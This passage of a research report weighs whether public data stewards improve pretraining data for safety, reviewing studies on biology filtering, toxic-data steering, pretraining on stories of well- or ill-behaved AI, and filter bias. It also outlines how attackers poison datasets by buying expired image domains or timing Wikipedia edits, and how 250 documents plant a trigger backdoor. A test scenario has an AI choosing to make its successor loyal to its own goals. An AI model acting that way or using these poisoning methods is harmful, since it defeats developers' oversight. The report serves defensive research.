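Filtering and mixing can matter as much as the licence. Nezhurina and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens from each of two open-web datasets. It scored 67 with the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC and 60 with FineWeb-Edu. This 7-point gap is as large as the one between FineWeb-Edu and the Comma mixture in the shorter runs.

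The shortage of openly licensed text will be harder to overcome. After filtering, the Common Pile has roughly 460 billion tokens, so a model would have to be trained on it almost 80 times over to match the amount of text used to train Qwen3 8B. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus, at 2 trillion tokens, is large enough only for small models. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But adding more patents and court rulings would not fix its weakness in everyday knowledge. A steward could do more to fix this by asking bloggers, hobby forums and local newspapers to license their writing.

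## Whether public stewardship improves data for alignment

Exam scores and programming tests are poor measures of whether a model will lie to its users or help someone make a weapon. Such behaviour depends partly on alignment-relevant data quality, the properties of training data that affect whether a model behaves safely and as intended. Public stewardship can improve a model's behaviour only if the choice of pretraining data affects it and public stewards choose better than companies. Researchers have tested the effect of the data in controlled experiments, but they have much less evidence about whether public stewards or companies choose it better.

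### Filtering out dangerous biology

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute and from EleutherAI, the steward of the Common Pile.

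"Deep Ignorance" trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The filters used a list of key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that someone could misuse. The stricter filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.42% of the main pretraining data. A less strict version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that contained these terms in the last stage of pretraining, which cut the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

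When the test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing on the dangerous topics, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, for 10,000 steps. Other researchers had undone most earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

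The attack still took little computing power in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two processors for each run. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The research dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. This supports the case for restricting access to the most hazardous biological data. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. A separate safeguard reduced this problem, but no model resisted fine-tuning and prompting together.

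Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed only the medical tokens and kept the rest of each document, that fraction fell to less than a seven-thousandth. Their largest model is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is a trend across small models, not a replication of the biology experiment at a larger scale. The trend is still encouraging, because a method that worked less well on bigger models would be of little use to leading developers.

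### When removing harmful text backfires

A steward that deletes everything harmful from its dataset can make a model less safe, according to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. Each model then had safety training and rarely complied with harmful requests afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to weaken earlier safety training.

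| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about ethics | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags on harmful passages | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The improvements came from text that language models wrote for the purpose, using harmful pages as source material. But the 8.4% may not hold under other attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of one of these models did not consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Attacks using prompts with several examples of harmful answers also succeeded.

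Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a dataset of cleaned web text, and mixed in posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, where 100 is worst.

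| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

As the model generates text, steering shifts its internal activity away from the pattern that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on few examples of a concept may represent it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages the others. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could indeed detect toxic text more accurately in a model trained on 4chan.

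Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Without steering, the model was more toxic than one trained without 4chan text, so releasing it without further work would have made things worse. Models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, which might explain a little of the difference, but extra text alone would hardly explain why the model became more toxic before steering and less toxic after it.

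These findings seem to contradict the success of the biology filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for removing knowledge than for removing propensities. A model needs precise facts to explain how to modify a virus, and only a few documents contain them, so deleting those documents works. Being rude or obeying a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere, so it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This hypothesis also fits Rathi and Radford's results, in which models trained with most of the medical text removed learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

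If the hypothesis is right, no single clean edition of a corpus would suit every developer. A steward would do better to leave the text in place and publish a separate score for each kind of harm, similar to Common Crawl's quality and topic labels. A developer could then remove virology text and keep some of the insulting text. Labels alone would not be enough for the most hazardous biology text, because they would also help an attacker find it.

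### Stories about AI

Web text also describes how AI systems behave, in news reports, safety research and a lot of science fiction about machines that turn on people. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might behave as these texts describe. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and reused that paper's unfiltered model for comparison.

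The study used 4,174 short scenarios, written with the help of a language model. In each, the model being tested chooses between two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. In one scenario, for example, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For about two-thirds of the scenarios, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI system faces a similar choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The remaining scenarios had no matching documents, so they test whether the documents' effect spreads to new situations.

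| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The stories of misaligned AI had no effect on the other scenarios, so the result is weak evidence that bad stories cause bad behaviour. The fall to 6% in scenarios without matching documents is much better evidence that good stories help. Part of the advantage lasted through posttraining. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good stories made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the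 unfiltered model. The model with good stories also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that making a short written choice is very different from acting as an AI agent with access to a company's computers. They also trained each model only once, and their method did not prevent a known problem in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.

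Adding a billion tokens at the very end of pretraining, half of them stories, worked almost as well as adding ten times as many stories from the beginning. A developer could therefore start with any reasonable web corpus and add the stories later. A steward could help by publishing a good collection of stories, as Tice and colleagues did, without rebuilding its archive.

### What filters remove by mistake

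A harm score is useful only if the filter that produces it detects harm. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails (models that check text while a chatbot is running) on sentences from a Common Crawl sample. They studied 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

One of the filters, a list of sexual words used to make C4, rejects any text containing a listed word, regardless of context. It accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for people described as cisgender. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. Two of the other filters flagged less than 10% of the same sentences mentioning Central Americans, so the bias comes largely from this list.

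Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters erase marginalised groups, but they cannot tell from their sample how often this happens. The 76.8% rate covers only flagged sentences, so it does not mean that the list removes three-quarters of all mentions of transgender people. To measure that, they would also need to count the mentions that passed every filter.

Two students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these was a plain description of how doctors examine warts, which a toxicity classifier had marked for removal. The students gave "political viewpoint" as a reason for keeping 54 sentences, although in the example Stranisci and colleagues print, every filter passed the sentence and only the guardrails flagged it. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, and two readers cannot represent everyone, so the true error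 rate is probably lower. The wart example still shows how a filter meant to make a model safer could remove health information from its training data. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a word list also report how often it flags text about different groups.

### Buying the websites a dataset points to

LAION's datasets are unusually exposed to data poisoning (deliberate tampering) because they link to images instead of storing them. If the owner of a linked domain stops paying for it, an attacker can take it over and replace the images. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

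*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could poison a dataset by buying expired domains that had hosted its images. In the English part of LAION-5B, 0.29% of the images were on expired domains. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains holding at least 0.01% of the images, or more than 230,000. COYO-700M, another list of image links, took nearly a year to compile, and an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of it when it was released.

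To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, though they never served a harmful picture. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, an earlier list, which made a model misidentify a picture they had chosen in 60% of attempts. A similar attack, which made a safety filter reject an innocent picture, worked more than 90% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

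Stewards that store the content themselves avoid this attack, because buying a domain today does not alter a page that Common Crawl saved in 2021. But an attacker can still change a page just before a steward copies it. For example, Wikipedia publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia for reuse twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who edits an article moments before it is copied can still get the edit into the permanent copy.

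### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a corpus's size gives it little protection against bad documents, although many people had assumed that a few would be lost among billions of good ones. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

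Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker therefore needs to control a roughly fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus, and a bigger web offers more places to put them.

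A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive safety training. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a finished model to make it obey harmful requests after a trigger, and there too the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

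As with illegal images, random checks would rarely find so few documents. If 250 were hidden in a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, a random sample of a million pages would have about an 11% chance of including one or more. An index like the one built by Altemir Marinas and colleagues would help only if someone already knew the trigger.

### What a steward can do about poisoning

| Measure | How it helps | What it misses |
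|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash of every file | Users can reject a file that has changed since the steward collected it | Material that was already malicious, and harmless changes that look like attacks |
| Keep dated versions | Investigators can find out when a page changed and return to an earlier copy | Models already trained on the bad version |
| Record each document's address, date and filters | Everyone can remove a malicious site's pages, even from derived datasets | An attacker who spreads documents over many sites |
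| Wait before copying pages that anyone can edit | Volunteers have time to reverse vandalism | Edits that nobody notices |

Hashes have limits as a safeguard against replaced pictures. LAION-5B came with hashes of each link and caption but not of the pictures, so they could not reveal whether a picture had been replaced. Two older datasets of faces did publish hashes of their pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the available download programs ignored them. Requiring exact matches would also have removed at least 45% of LAION-400M, because about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed by August 2022, mostly, it seems, for innocent reasons. A steward that stores the pictures itself avoids this loss but takes on the legal risk of possessing them.

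Keeping old versions also conflicts with removal requests. A steward could delete an article's text but keep its address, date and hash, so investigators could still trace what the corpus had contained.

Openness helps attackers. They can use a public list of links to choose which domains to buy, and a public schedule to time their edits. If the steward publishes its filter, an attacker can test poisoned documents privately and plant only those that pass. A filter for hazardous material can also help people find it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data as a precaution, but they published the filtering code, and anyone can run it on DCLM.

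Secrecy only partly protects companies, since they collect text from the same web, and an attacker can plant a few thousand documents in the hope that 250 get through. A Moscow-based propaganda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Altemir Marinas and colleagues. Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their research is justified because attackers have to choose their documents first, and defenders can then inspect both the data and the model. The same argument supports open corpora, provided somebody inspects them. A steward could publish its general filters and keep a few tests for poisoning secret until it has finished collecting data.

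### Do public stewards choose better?

The best argument for public stewards is that outsiders can check their work. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Stranisci and colleagues could test the word list used to filter C4 because it was public, and their criticism gives the makers of other datasets a reason to stop using the list.

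Public stewards can also save developers from repeating the same work. The biology filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. If 50 developers each ran it on the same corpus, they would use 144,000 processor-hours to get the same result. But a mistake in a shared filter reaches every model that depends on it, which is how the list of sexual words spread. If companies filtered their data separately, they would make more mistakes in total, but fewer that affected everyone.

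A steward can also document its choices in a standard form. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for every new dataset, with the distribution of harm scores and the frequency of phrases from 14 categories of harmful content. A company could publish one too, but a steward with a public purpose has less reason to keep it secret. Few public corpora come with anything as thorough as the risk ratings in the Dutch GPT-NL corpus, so this advantage is still mostly potential.

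Public stewards are at a disadvantage because they have less money than large AI companies. Marin's catalogue of open datasets is about 46 times the size of the corpus filtered in *Deep Ignorance*. If processing time grew in proportion, filtering the catalogue for dangerous biology alone would take about 130,000 processor-hours, and other kinds of harm would need their own filters. The expense would be negligible for a large AI company but noticeable for a charity as small as Common Crawl. Small staffs also fix mistakes slowly, as when LAION took eight months to reissue its image list.

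Most stewards never see how models trained on their data behave, whereas a company can trace a user's complaint back to the training mixture, change the mixture and test the next model. This feedback matters because, as Li and colleagues argue, nobody can judge pretraining data properly without considering posttraining. A steward that looked only at the text would probably have removed every 4chan post. EleutherAI avoids the problem by training models as well as collecting data, and stewards that only collect data could work with a university that trains models.

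Some stewards have a duty to preserve what they hold. A library that rewrote racist passages in old books, as Maini and colleagues rewrote web pages, would fail the historians who rely on it. It could keep the originals and issue a separate edition for training, but would then need staff to maintain both. Common Crawl has no legal duty to preserve its archive, but researchers value it partly because it records the web as it was.

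Companies have more money and better feedback, but they have commercial reasons to favour test scores over safety, and outsiders cannot see how they balance the two. Public stewards therefore seem better suited to collecting, labelling and documenting text, and developers to choosing the final mixture. This judgement rests on each side's incentives and resources, because the experiments on filtering, stories and toxic text changed the data but did not compare the organisations that chose it. The tests of the Comma models did compare corpora from different organisations, but they measured ability rather than safety.

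The experiments show that public corpora make safety research possible. Tice and colleagues say their work would not have happened without open contributions from EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face and others, which spared them from scraping whole datasets. Companies can do similar research on private data, but outsiders would find it much harder to check.

### An experiment that would compare stewards

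Researchers could run a fair test by giving four public stewards and four companies the same raw web pages, budget and deadline, and asking each to produce a training corpus of 500 billion tokens. An independent laboratory would train identical models on the eight corpora, three times each to allow for chance, and give every model the same posttraining. Companies that did not want to publish their corpora could submit them through a secure computing environment.

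The laboratory would measure several kinds of safety, because a corpus may do well on one and badly on another:

- how much the model knows about dangerous biology, before and after hostile fine-tuning
- how often it obeys harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning
- how often it makes misaligned choices, preferably in long tasks with real tools
- how well it answers questions about health and about minority groups

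It would also measure general ability, so that nobody could win with a model that was safe only because it was useless. The stewards would not see the questions in advance, because they could then fill their corpora with text written to match the questions.

The laboratory would need to test for poisoning separately. Before handing over the raw pages, it could hide 250 documents with a harmless backdoor among them, then count how many reached each corpus and check whether the trigger worked. After the corpora were finished, it could give each steward a list of the bad documents and time the repair.

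An equal-budget round would show which organisations choose data better, but in practice their budgets are far from equal. The laboratory could run a second round in which each organisation spent what it normally would. If public stewards did well in the first round and badly in the second, the remedy would be more funding. A third round could keep the same steward and change only who writes the filtering rules, for example by comparing its staff with a panel of writers, users and people whom the text describes. That would test whether shared rule-making improves the data, which a comparison of charities with companies cannot do.

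The experiment would be expensive, because training 24 models would take roughly 480,000 processor-hours per round, based on the 20,000 or so that Tice and colleagues needed for each of theirs. Even then, comparing eight organisations, four of each type, could reveal only a clear difference. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight come top, so if the type of steward made no difference, one group would still take all four top places about 3% of the time (2/70). With three organisations in each group, the figure would be 10% (2/20), which is too high to rule out luck.
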